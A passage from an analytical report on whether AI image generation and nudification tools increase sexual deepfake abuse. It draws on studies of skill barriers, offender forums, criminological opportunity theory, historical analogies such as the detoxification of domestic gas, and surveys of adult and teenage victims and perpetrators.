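| Training an adapter, 2024 | About 20, sometimes 200 | 24 GB of graphics memory | Free software, expensive card | 15 minutes, as advertised (Hawkins and colleagues) | Following a tutorial |
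| One-photograph models on a home computer, early 2026 | One | 8 GB for images, 24 GB for video | Free software, cost of the card | 5 to 50 minutes for a video (Cui and colleagues) | Following a guide |
| Nudification website, July 2024 | One | Any device with a browser | $0.31 per image on average (Gibson and colleagues) | No measurement | Uploading a picture and paying |
| Chatbot inside a platform, early 2026 | One, often already posted | Any device with the platform | An account, later a paid one | No measurement | Writing a request |

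Several of these figures describe what sellers and teachers promise. Gibson and colleagues recorded the features that sites advertised but did not upload anyone's picture, because they thought it unethical to send images of real people to such businesses. None of these studies measured how often a website produces a convincing result. A first picture also costs more than the average price. All 19 automated sites sold subscriptions, and the four with a single price charged an average of $16 a month. Eight offered a free trial but blurred the result or put a large watermark on it.

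Much of the progress in the table had little to do with skill. Needing one photograph instead of 20 made it possible to target people with few pictures online, but it would help an expert as much as a beginner. Moving from a home computer to a website removed the need for a graphics card as well as the need to install anything. The knowledge required fell most when software took over matching skin and light, and when websites took over running the software.

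### Borrowed skill

A person who lacks a skill can still pay someone who has it. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* counted 593 offers of AI-enabled sexual content on a large freelance website, some of them for training a custom model. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied a model-sharing site where users post paid requests, called bounties, and found 321 requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them of women. Only 24 of the 321 were openly sexual, but this is weak evidence of what buyers wanted, because a buyer can later use an ordinary likeness to make sexual content.

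Downloading a model takes less skill than training one. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged as depicting celebrities on one sharing site in December 2024, with almost 15 million downloads. Only 2,804 users had uploaded them, and one user had uploaded 975. On average, there were more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. One person may download many models, so there were fewer downloaders than downloads, but probably far more people downloaded a model than trained one.

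Operators of nudification websites also rely on other people's technical skills. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) distinguishes independently developed models, the software that lets people use them, and the services that sell finished images. Someone can work in one layer without understanding the one beneath it. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold access to their own model for $20 to $299, so that a customer could open another nudification business without training a model.

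Teaching differs from other ways of lending someone a skill because the learner keeps it. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros and colleagues studied teaching using 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, all dated from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They analysed only text and did not look at images. For 4chan, they labelled 400 posts by hand according to what the poster was doing, then trained a classifier to label the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 at identifying roles, such as teacher or requester, and 0.68 at identifying actions.

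The two venues suited people with different levels of skill. On 4chan, 75% of requests for resources were for tools people could use to make images themselves, and about 30% of reactions to links to commercial nudification products were negative. One popular model came up 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit. The Reddit forums were more useful to people who wanted an app to do the work. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 submissions there that mentioned at least one of 54 commercial apps, and two-thirds of these included a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits. But unskilled people also used 4chan, where the threads contained 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image.

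Medeiros and colleagues call people who share tools or answer requests for them "educators". Educators wrote 3,659 of the 4chan posts, or 1.3%. The researchers wanted to see whether educators helped newcomers become creators, but more than 95% of posts were anonymous, so they could follow only 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images at some point, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role, usually by joining the conversation. Forty of the 71, or 56.3%, had interacted with an educator before they became creators.

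This is an association, and the comparison needed to interpret it is missing. Another 219 named users never posted an image. If 56% of them had also interacted with educators, such contact would not help predict who becomes a creator. Even a large difference between the groups could arise because determined people ask more questions and would have learned anyway. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that 56.3% may be a lower bound, since they could not count people who had become creators before June. Omitting those people makes the number of transitions too low, but including them could raise or lower the percentage.

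The figure may also miss a lot of learning, because each new thread linked to the same written guides, which a reader could follow without talking to anyone. On a different 4chan board in early 2026, Cui and colleagues found that 17 of the 61 most active named providers of images gave practical advice. This suggests that teaching is common among skilled users, but it doesn't show how many people learn from them.

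### Whether AI removed the need for skill or moved it

The customer of a nudification website now needs almost no skill to produce an image. The process still takes skill, but AI has moved it to the people who build models, adapt them, run services and write guides. Before AI, a man could also rely on someone else's skill by asking a stranger with Photoshop, but now more people can do so at once.

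A human editor has time for only so many requests. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros and colleagues found that only 0.4% of requests for an image received one in reply, while Cui and colleagues matched 22.6% of requests to an image on the board they studied. The gap is partly due to method, because Cui and colleagues counted any fake of the same person in the same thread, while Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies. By either count, most requests to strangers went unfilled. Software, unlike a human editor, can serve each new customer without taking up more of its maker's time.

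The skill built into a published model also remains available after its maker leaves a forum, whereas a teacher who leaves stops answering questions. Most of the sexual models that Cui and colleagues found people sharing were on an archive of models from other sites. The original sites had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. Banning skilled users should therefore slow the arrival of new tools more than it reduces the use of existing ones.

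People were still asking strangers on 4chan for images in 2026, years after websites had begun to sell them for less than a dollar. This fits badly with the idea that skill is now the main obstacle. Some people may have been unable to pay or may have distrusted the sites, and others may have wanted an audience. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that public humiliation of the target was a common motive and that posters hoped to attract other users. A request on a forum is therefore poor evidence that the person could not have obtained the image alone.

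### Three usable measures

The most direct measure of a skill barrier is the share of untrained people who succeed at a task within a fixed time. Mehta and colleagues measured this twice. When students chose their own tools, 23.1% made a complete fake video with sound. The researchers later invited the same students back and gave them specific programs and short tutorials, and 17 of the 29 who came (58.6%) succeeded. Finding the right tool was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

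The size of the improvement is less certain because the students had already practised once and ten had dropped out, perhaps including some of the least able. All the students had taken at least one course in computing or visual effects, and anyone stuck for more than ten minutes could ask a researcher for direction. Students succeeded if they finished the task with a suitable tool, but five people who examined the videos from the first session found none of them convincing with the sound on. Requiring a convincing video would have reduced the 23.1% success rate to zero, so a study should define success in advance, ideally by whether the victim's acquaintances would believe the picture.

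Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make sexual images of unwilling people, so any such test needs a harmless substitute. Mehta and colleagues used a video in which a colleague announced that it was fake. Changing the colour of a consenting person's coat in a photo would be a closer match for an image tool. A substitute will overstate success with mainstream products that refuse sexual requests, and may understate it for a service that specialises in them. The share who succeed also doesn't measure who would want to try, or who would get help from a friend. Running the test once with people working alone and once with forums and guides allowed would at least show how much of their success depended on that help.

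The number of minutes a person needs to get a usable result can show a change that the success rate misses. If nearly everyone succeeds with two tools, but one takes an evening and the other a minute, the second makes it easier to act on impulse and to target more victims. When many people fail, an average time can be misleading. Averaging only the times of the nine students who finished would ignore the 30 who did not, and would make a difficult program look quick. It is better to report what share had finished after 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. Researchers should also separate time spent learning and working from time spent waiting, because a faster graphics card shortens only the wait. Neither figure accounts for money, or for how much an extra half-hour would weaken a person's resolve.

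Counting the steps that need expertise is the cheapest of the three methods and the only one that requires no volunteers. A researcher writes the crime script for a tool and marks each step that an untrained adult could not complete with ordinary instructions. Gibson and colleagues used a walkthrough in which they recorded every screen from arriving at the site to leaving it, and this method could supply the script without anyone creating an image. But the total depends on how finely the researcher divides the steps, and a slightly difficult step counts the same as an almost impossible one.

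Success rates for each step correct some of that. If p₁ is the share of people who complete the first step, and each later p is the share of those remaining who complete the next, the share who finish a four-step script is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose a task has three easy steps, each of which 90% of people complete, and one hard step, which 50% complete. About 36% will finish the task (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). A tool that removes only the hard step raises that figure to 73%, while one that removes all three easy steps raises it to 50%. Counting the steps removed would rank the second tool higher, even though the first lets more people finish.

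All three measures lose their usefulness as tools improve. A nudification website and a chatbot inside a social platform may both succeed nearly 100% of the time, take about a minute and require no expert steps. If one still leads to more abuse, the difference must come from price, access, fear or conscience, which a test of skill will not detect.

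## Whether easier abuse means more abuse: opportunity theory

Opportunity theory is the branch of criminology that studies whether making a crime easier produces more of it. The rival view is that people offend because of their upbringing, personality or circumstances, and that opportunity only determines when, where and how they do it. If the rival view is right, nearly everyone who now commits abuse with AI would have committed it without AI, and the incidence uplift from AI is close to zero. Ronald Clarke worked on the question at the British Home Office from the early 1970s. In a 2012 retrospective, he recalled that he and his colleagues published the study *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976 but took another 22 years to assert in print that opportunity is a cause of crime.

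### Offenders, targets and resources

Routine activity theory, proposed by Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson in 1979, holds that a typical crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet without a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would discourage the offence. Crime can therefore rise while the number of people inclined to commit it stays the same. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), for example, attributes the burglary boom of the 1960s and 1970s to more homes standing empty during the day and the goods inside becoming lighter. The weight of the smallest television on sale in a given year was the best predictor of that year's burglary rate.

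The theory fits synthetic image abuse only in part. A photograph on a public profile is a suitable target, and a teenager alone with a phone has no guardian nearby, but both were true before image generators existed. The generators changed the offender's means, which the original theory left out. Ekblom and Tilley (2000) added means to the theory in *Going equipped*, arguing that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so, and that criminologists should study how those resources develop and spread. On this account, a profile picture is an opportunity only for someone who has a nudification app or can edit photographs.

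The rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish in the 1980s, describes the offender's decision. Offenders weigh benefits against effort and risk, though hastily and with poor information. Felson and Clarke add that they care more about immediate pleasure, and about the chance that someone will stop them on the spot, than about eventual punishment. A simple version of the decision is that a person acts when

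b > e + r + c

where b is the benefit he expects, e the effort, r the risk as he sees it, and c the discomfort of doing something he thinks wrong. Suppose a new tool cuts e from 5 to 1. The new offenders are the people for whom b − r − c lies between 1 and 5. There may be very many of them or hardly any, so the size of the drop in effort does not determine the size of the rise in abuse.

### The argument in five premises

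The case that AI increases interpersonal abuse can be set out as follows.

1. Many people have a weak or passing motive to abuse someone.
2. Effort stops most of them.
3. AI removes much of that effort.
4. Most of them would not have done equal harm by other means.
5. No new deterrent offsets the change.

Each premise can be partly true, and the expected increase shrinks as any of them weakens.

### Weak and passing motives

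Experiments on weak motives have mostly involved minor wrongdoing. Felson and Clarke cite American researchers in the 1920s who gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation. Sexual humiliation is much worse than cheating, and conscience presumably holds more people back from it.

Interviews with offenders are more directly relevant. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the Australian interviews with perpetrators and victims. A recruitment company found the participants in June 2024 among people who had agreed to be contacted for research. The ten perpetrators, eight of them men, had an average age of 37. Several described curiosity about the technology, especially those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One made fakes of male friends for parties and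 thought the fakes were funny.

Revenge was a motive only where a relationship had ended or someone had rejected an advance. One man put fake sexual images of his former partner on three dating apps. Another sent fakes of a former partner, who was also his employee, to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. He said he was out of control with anger and was surprised afterwards at how far he had gone. His motive was strong but may have been brief, and a quick tool lets a person act on such a motive before it fades.

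The interviews give only limited support to the idea of a merely curious offender. Curiosity was rarely the sole motive, and all ten perpetrators had shared images as well as made them. Interest in the software does not explain the sharing. Flynn and colleagues also interviewed only people who had acted. Testing the premise would require an estimate of how many others have felt the same curiosity or anger and done nothing.

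### Whether effort stops people

A case that Felson and Clarke describe suggests that small obstacles can stop a large share of offenders. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief had to bring a helmet or risk attracting attention. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell, so thefts of other vehicles can have replaced few of the motorcycle thefts. Bringing a helmet requires planning but no skill, and most of the thefts were apparently unplanned.

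The other case involves skill directly. Passengers on the London Underground used fake coins, or slugs, in ticket machines. Any schoolboy could make a slug that passed for 50 pence, and at the peak the machines received nearly 95,000 of these a month. A slug that passed for a pound was worth twice as much but required metalworking equipment and practice. The machines never took more than 3,500 of those a month, so at its peak the easy version was at least 27 times as common. The comparison is imperfect, because one skilled person can make many slugs and the two kinds turned up at different stations, but it is a rare example of two versions of one offence that differ mainly in difficulty.

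However, cheating a ticket machine has no identifiable victim. Someone thinking of making a fake of a classmate has to overcome conscience as well as effort, and if conscience is what stops him, an easier tool will make little difference.

### How much effort AI removes

The perpetrators in Flynn and colleagues' study found the tools easy to use. One searched for a website, uploaded a picture and let the site do the rest, while another was surprised and rather frightened by how simple it was. These accounts are consistent with the fall in the skill barrier since 2017. However, AI removed much less effort for a former partner who already had real intimate photographs than for a classmate.

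Offenders also have a reason to stress how easy the abuse was. In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described "techniques of neutralization", the excuses people use to break a rule without thinking badly of themselves. One is denying responsibility, and Flynn and colleagues interpret some of the remarks about easy AI tools as examples of this. An offender who says the tools made it easy may be describing the crime accurately, excusing it, or both.

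Other excuses concerned the harm or the victim. Perpetrators called their images jokes or art. One belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures from a woman's subscription account, and most of the group considered her "fair game" because she had posted the originals. Fake images also give perpetrators an additional excuse, that the images aren't real. AI may therefore weaken conscience as well as reduce effort, and slowing the tool down would not restore conscience.

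### Suicide after domestic gas lost its poison

The hardest premise to test is whether people would have done equal harm by other means, and the interviews contain evidence for both answers. Seven of the ten perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed had also abused real images, so some of them evidently had another method. But the man who made fakes of his friends in sexual scenes could hardly have found real photographs of such scenes. The interviews also do not establish which kind of abuse came first.

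The classic evidence on this point comes from suicide, which is not a crime but is usually thought to have deep motives. In the 1950s, British household gas contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. Producers then switched from coal to oil as a raw material, and later to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. They did this to save money, not in response to the suicide rate. The table uses the yearly counts for England and Wales in Felson and Clarke, with deaths by other methods found by subtraction.

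| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |

Between 1958 and 1975, annual gas suicides fell by 2,614 and suicides by other methods rose by 1,009, so total suicides fell by 30%. If all the additional people who died by other methods would once have used gas, their deaths offset 39% of the fall in gas suicides. The true figure may be smaller, because about two-thirds of the rise in other methods came before 1963, when gas suicides had barely begun to fall. Clarke adds that gas suicides followed the carbon monoxide content of the gas supply year by year, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

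Britain was a favourable case. Felson and Clarke wrote that other countries had confirmed the finding, but the results in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) are more mixed. After gas became safer, total suicide rates rose by 12% in West Germany, 17% in Australia, 20% in Japan, 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium. Lim and colleagues attribute changes in other methods to existing trends rather than to the loss of gas. One reason for the contrast is that gas accounted for half of suicides in England and Wales but only about 4% in Belgium, so its loss there could hardly have affected the total. That explanation works less well for the Netherlands, where the share was about a fifth. In the wider literature, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) assessed 20 reviews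 of attempts to limit access to suicide methods and rated the quality of 12 as critically low.

AI added an easy method of abuse, so the arrival of a new suicide method is a closer parallel than the loss of an old one. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examines three such arrivals. When gas suicide spread in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, the male rate for gas rose by 7.4 per 100,000 and the rate for all other methods fell by 0.9. Total suicide rose by 29% among men and 61% among women, although the First World War had disturbed the rates just before 1919. A different method spread there between 1975 and 1992, and the male total rose by 23%. The female total fell by 46%, but few women used the new method. In Taiwan, the male total rose by 71% between 1999 and 2006, but it had been climbing since 1992, and Thomas and colleagues could not tell how many of the deaths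 would not have happened without the new method.

Like domestic gas, a nudification app puts an easy method within reach at home, where a person could use it during a passing state of mind. But the suicide figures count deaths, not attempts. As Lim and colleagues explain, someone who loses access to a lethal method may not attempt suicide, may delay the attempt, or may use a method they are more likely to survive. Similarly, a man who cannot make a fake may spread a rumour instead, which is still abuse, though perhaps less harmful.

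These differences mostly make the case weaker for image tools. Many suicidal crises pass, while a man who wants revenge may still want it next month. People could not make the gas supply poisonous again, but a new app can replace one that closes. People also differ in the alternatives they have. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that the shift from gas to overdose in England and Wales was clearest among women and younger men. With image abuse, former partners should be the most likely to switch to other methods, because they are the most likely to have real photographs.

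### Handguns in Seattle and Vancouver

A comparison of two cities tests whether a more powerful tool makes the same conflict more harmful. *Handgun regulations, crime, assaults, and homicide* (Sloan et al., 1988) compared Seattle with Vancouver, a similar Canadian city with stricter handgun laws, from 1980 to 1986. Burglary and robbery rates were similar. The risk of assault was 16–18% higher in Seattle, but firearm assaults were seven times as common there. The risk of dying by homicide was 1.63 times as high in Seattle as in Vancouver (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.08). Nearly all the excess came from handgun murder, which was 4.8 times as likely in Seattle. Homicide by other means was about equally common in both cities, so people in Vancouver did not appear to substitute other methods of killing for scarce handguns.

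Two cities can differ in many ways besides their gun laws. In *The Impact of Gun Control and Gun Ownership Levels on Violence Rates*, Kleck and Patterson used data from all 170 American cities with at least 100,000 people in 1980. Their statistical method was meant to account for the possibility that violence leads people to buy guns. They found that gun prevalence generally did not produce a net increase in total rates of violence. The two results are partly compatible, since guns could make fights deadlier without making them more frequent.

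The handgun study supports only part of the argument about AI. It suggests that a tool can make existing hostility more harmful. With AI, for example, a man who would have insulted a former partner online might instead send her colleagues a fake sexual video. The study provides little evidence that a tool creates more attackers, because assault rates were nearly the same in the two cities. The comparison is also imperfect because an attacker with a gun can kill in a moment, while the harm from a fake image depends on who sees it and how they react.

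### Whether new deterrents offset the change

If punishment became more likely as abuse became easier, the two changes could cancel out. Flynn and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2024. None of the ten perpetrators had faced legal sanctions. Three victims had tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action. Officers advised one of them to change her phone number and told another to delete the picture. Flynn and colleagues had chosen Australia partly because it already had criminal laws against such abuse and a regulator that could order images removed.

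The law has since tightened. In 2024, Australia introduced a federal offence of sharing sexual deepfakes. In Britain, an offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults was due to come into force on 29 June 2026, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's briefing *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). The premise is therefore weaker now than it was in 2024. Rational choice theory suggests that a distant and unlikely penalty will deter few people. But the people whom AI draws into abuse have weak motives and little to gain, so even a modest risk might deter them.

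### Displacement

Offenders who lose one opportunity for crime may find another. Felson and Clarke distinguish five forms of this displacement, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. If displacement were always complete, removing an opportunity would not reduce crime, and adding one would not increase it.

Studies rarely find that displacement is complete. Felson and Clarke cite a Dutch review of 55 studies, in which 22 found no displacement and 33 found some, but none found that the displaced crime equalled the crime prevented. Clarke reports a later review of 102 studies, of which 68 found no displacement and 39 found that crime also fell outside the area or targets of the measure. Such studies can miss displacement to places the researchers did not look, as could easily happen when offenders can move to a private chat group.

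The amount of displacement depends on which alternatives remain. From 1971, manufacturers in England fitted steering locks only to new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. Germany required the locks on all cars, and thefts fell and stayed low. Closing a single nudification website resembles the English policy because a personally motivated offender can easily switch apps, even if he would not switch targets. Evidence that people turn to other apps after one closes would show that the apps are interchangeable, but not that these people would have committed the abuse without any AI.

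Felson and Clarke go further and infer that if removing opportunities reduces crime, adding them must increase it. This is plausible, but the two effects need not be equal. Someone who learns that his friends admire the abusive pictures he makes with an app may keep making them after the app is banned, using a method he would not have bothered to learn before. The ban would then reduce abuse by less than the app had increased it.

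### The charge that the theory is a truism

The criminologist Mike Sutton argues in *On why Opportunity Cannot be a Cause of Crime* that routine activity theory merely describes completed crimes. It counts a guardian as incapable if the offender succeeds and capable if he fails, so nobody can know whether an opportunity existed until the crime is over, and no evidence could prove the theory wrong. Sutton wants criminologists to measure in advance how vulnerable targets are and how capable and motivated offenders are, and then test whether these measurements predict crime.

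Opportunity theorists often reply with a thought experiment by Gloria Laycock and Nick Tilley, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 9* repeats, about a society that abandons all locks, ticket checks and baggage screening. Almost everyone expects crime would rise. The example makes the theory believable but is not an answer to Sutton, because the change is extreme and doesn't show how much a moderate one would matter.

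It is better to define opportunity by something measurable before the offence. Chemists could measure the carbon monoxide in household gas without knowing how many people had died, and the German helmet fines had a starting date. For image tools, researchers can record the price, the minutes required and the share of novices who succeed. The claim that abuse rises when an opportunity exists is close to a truism, but these measures would let researchers test whether abuse rises when the time needed falls from an evening to a minute. Sutton's criticism still applies to anyone who attributes every rise in abuse to opportunity and every failure to rise to a lack of motive.

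### Entitlement and gender norms

Feminist researchers start by asking why offenders want to humiliate women. The work that Flynn and colleagues review attributes this to unequal power and to norms that treat women as objects. Male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988, adds that some men learn from their friends that abusing women is normal and gain status by doing it. On this account, AI gives men another way to act on an existing sense of entitlement, and restricting the tools does not address the cause.

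Who the victims are also supports this view. In 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, reported that 97% of the illegal AI images it assessed showed girls. Boys also post photographs, so access to pictures cannot explain the difference. The software may explain some of it, since the developer of an early undressing app trained it only on women. But that choice presumably reflected what customers wanted. Norms also played a part when the victims were male. Two perpetrators in Flynn and colleagues' study made fakes that mocked male friends by presenting them as gay.

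Opportunity theorists can reply that they take the supply of likely offenders as given, and that entitlement explains who offends and against whom better than it explains a sudden rise, because norms usually change more slowly than software. The two accounts conflict mainly over substitution. If a controlling man will always find some way to degrade his partner, an app changes only his method. One victim in the Australian interviews described her former partner's fakes as an extension of his earlier abuse, and he might well have abused her in another way without the app. The substitution argument is weaker for a man who wants to amuse his friends, because they may not reward another form of abuse.

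Comparing places with the same tools but different norms could help separate explanations based on opportunity from those based on norms. If equally easy tools led to much more abuse where contempt for women was more common, both would matter, and the effect of each would depend on the other.

### Whether a tool can create a motive

The argument so far has assumed that people have a motive before they encounter the tool. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) applies psychologist Michael Seto's model, which separates the motivation to offend from the factors that help a person act on it. Generative AI seems to be one of those factors, but some criminologists think that situations can also create motives. Clarke credits Richard Wortley with showing that a situation can prompt a crime as well as permit it. Clarke also claims that a proliferation of easy opportunities can draw in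 people with no existing disposition to offend, though he admits that the evidence for this and his other claims needs strengthening.

Curiosity about the software is the clearest example of a motive that depends on the tools existing. One of the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed described a "God like buzz" at being able to create such an image. Advertisements can also give people the idea, and Flynn and colleagues note that nudification apps have advertised on Instagram and X. They conclude that the tools, together with the acceptance of such images and the apparent lack of punishment, have given more people both the capacity and the motivation to offend. Their interviews make this plausible but cannot establish it, since a person may not know whether he had the desire before he encountered the app.

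Motives that depend on novelty may not last. Felson and Clarke observe that thieves lose interest in a product once almost everyone owns it. A fake that impressed an offender's friends in 2020 may not impress them when any of them could make one, so easier tools could reduce the status that some offenders seek. Revenge and the wish for control would not fade in the same way. If novelty matters, abuse motivated by curiosity should peak and then decline even as the tools improve.

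### Predictions that data could refute

If AI brings in people with weak motives, more offenders should have no history of harassment, domestic abuse or sharing real intimate images. Finding that people with such a history accounted for nearly all the growth in abuse would seriously weaken the argument. Researchers would have to establish the order of events, because someone who started with an AI app and later shared real photographs would otherwise look like an established abuser.

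The share of targets whom the offender knows should also rise. This is a weak test by itself, because tools that need only one photograph would shift abuse towards private individuals even if the number of offenders stayed the same. A sharper prediction is that abuse of classmates and colleagues should grow faster than abuse of former partners, whose abusers more often had real pictures to use. Equal growth would suggest that the new ability mattered less than expected.

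Total abuse should also increase. If sharing of real images, harassment and hand-made fakes together fell by as much as synthetic image abuse rose, and the harm to each victim stayed the same, AI would have replaced older methods without adding to total abuse. Abuse should also rise soon after a tool becomes easier to use or reaches a new group of users. A steady rise unrelated to such changes would fit a gradual shift in norms better.

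Finally, abuse should fall when small obstacles return, such as a fee, a delay or the removal of an app from the main app stores. Occasional offenders should drop out in larger numbers than persistent ones. Closing a site for sharing fakes, such as MrDeepFakes, is a less direct test because the tools for making them remain available. If abuse returns to its old level within weeks while the obstacle remains, either offenders have found an equally easy tool or effort was never what held them back. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether other easy tools were available at the time.

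## What surveys say about victims and offenders

Testing these predictions requires knowing how many people commit synthetic image abuse, when they began and whom they target. Anonymous surveys are the most direct way to find out, because people may admit in them to acts they would deny to the police. But the results range from 1.8% of adults in ten countries to 55.3% of American teenagers. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a yes, and some probably comes from respondents who answered without reading the questions.

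A team led by Rebecca Umbach of Google and Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne ran the two largest surveys of adults. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, conducted in ten countries in mid-2023. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the later one, which covered three countries. Google also funded the wider project, according to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. British police commissioned a survey of attitudes, which Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes.

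The main surveys of teenagers are American. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, published *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, published *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Steel (2026) reports the highest figures, in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*.

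| Survey | Sample | Recruitment | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, May–June 2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | YouGov's online panels, with quotas | Made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video, or suffered this, since age 18 | 1.8% offenders, 2.2% victims |
| Umbach's later survey, in Hedrih | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | Online panels of Sago, a market research company | Made, shared or threatened to share a fake or altered sexual image without permission, since age 18 | 3.2% with AI, 1.4% without AI |
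| Science & Technology in Policing | 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales | "Nationally representative" | Opinions of sexual deepfakes, and whether people had seen any | 14% had seen one of someone they knew; no offending rate |
| Thorn, September–October 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Online, with minors recruited through caregivers | Whether anyone had made a deepfake nude of them or of someone they knew | 6% of those aged 13–17 were victims, 10% knew one |
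| Steel, January 2025 | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Qualtrics panel, through parents | Use of nudification tools, on themselves or others | 55.3% had made an image, 36.3% were victims |
| Common Sense Media, November–December 2025 | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Opt-in panels, through parents | Ever created AI nudes or sexual content, including of fictional people | 8% had made some, 9% had shared some |

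### Adults

The ten-country survey counted only deepfake videos. Umbach and colleagues first asked about digitally altered sexual images in general, then asked people who reported any experience of these whether the material was a video and whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who had only put a classmate's photograph through a nudification app would not have counted. Of all respondents, 1.0% had created a deepfake, 1.0% had threatened to share one and 0.7% had shared one. Some had done more than one of these things, so 1.8% had done at least one (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.2%).

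The same questionnaire included another question about creation, which went only to the 28.1% of respondents who knew at least a little about deepfake pornography. In response, 0.6% of the whole sample said they had made deepfake pornography of an ordinary person. The two questions differ in scope, but for behaviour this rare, small changes in wording can shift the result by a large fraction.

Other results from the same researchers' ten-country surveys help establish a baseline. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found that 22.6% of adults had suffered some form of image-based sexual abuse, about ten times the share who said they had been targeted with a deepfake video. Henry, Ray and Stevens report that 4.8% of adults admitted sextortion, whereas only 1.0% admitted threatening someone with a deepfake. *Perpetration of Image-Based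 Sexual Abuse*, an online panel survey of 6,109 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, found that 17.5% admitted at least one form of such abuse. If these figures are roughly right, many potential users of AI tools already had another way to abuse someone.

The later survey included still images. It asked, for example, how often people had "posted, sent, or shown" a fake or altered sexual image of another adult without permission. Döring and Le (2026) also cite its overall figure of 3.2%. The rates by country were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US, which average 4.1%. The overall figure is lower probably because it weights each country by population, as Umbach and colleagues did in 2024. Weighting by the number of adults gives about 3.2%, because more than three-quarters of the adults in the three countries live in the US. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects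 the US rate, and the UK rate is nearly twice as high.

The rise from 1.8% to 3.2% does not show that offending grew. The American rate was 2.6% in both surveys, even though the later one counted photographs as well as videos. The Australian rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. The surveys had roughly 1,600 and 2,400 respondents per country, so sampling error alone could hide or create a change of about one percentage point. The researchers also switched panel companies between surveys.

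The 1.4% who reported altered images made without AI are more useful for estimating uplift. Adults have been able to edit photographs for decades and have had easy AI tools for only a few years, yet more than twice as many people reported using AI. This suggests that AI has increased the number of people who make or use sexual fakes. It is weaker evidence that AI has increased the number of abusers, because some AI users would otherwise have edited a picture by hand or shared a real one. A further 0.3% had needed no tool because they threatened to share altered images that did not exist.

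Viewing AI-generated sexual images is much more common than offending. In the three-country survey, 18% of adults had deliberately viewed them. In England and Wales, 21% said they had viewed a sexual deepfake of a stranger and 14% one of somebody they knew. Neither result shows how many people make the images, since one picture can reach a whole school. About a quarter of people in the British survey agreed that such deepfakes were acceptable or felt neutral about them, but this figure combines approval with indifference, so it doesn't show how many approve.

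### Why the teenage figures are so far apart

Survey estimates of image abuse varied widely even before AI. Umbach, Henry and Beard cite studies in which between 1.1% and 28.5% of people had had an intimate image shared without consent. Some of these studies recruited students, some covered only online sharing, and "intimate", "nude" and "sexual" can mean different things to respondents. Surveys about AI have the same problems, and some also count images that harm nobody.

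Steel's 55.3% is the share of teenagers who had used a nudification tool to make an image of themselves, the most common use of these tools in the survey, so it is not a rate of abuse. Sharing such an image with a willing partner is legally risky in the US but not synthetic image abuse. The figures closest to abuse are the 36.3% who said someone had made an image of them without permission and the 33.2% who said someone had shared one. These are still more than five times Thorn's 6%, so the inclusion of consensual images and images of oneself explains only part of the gap.

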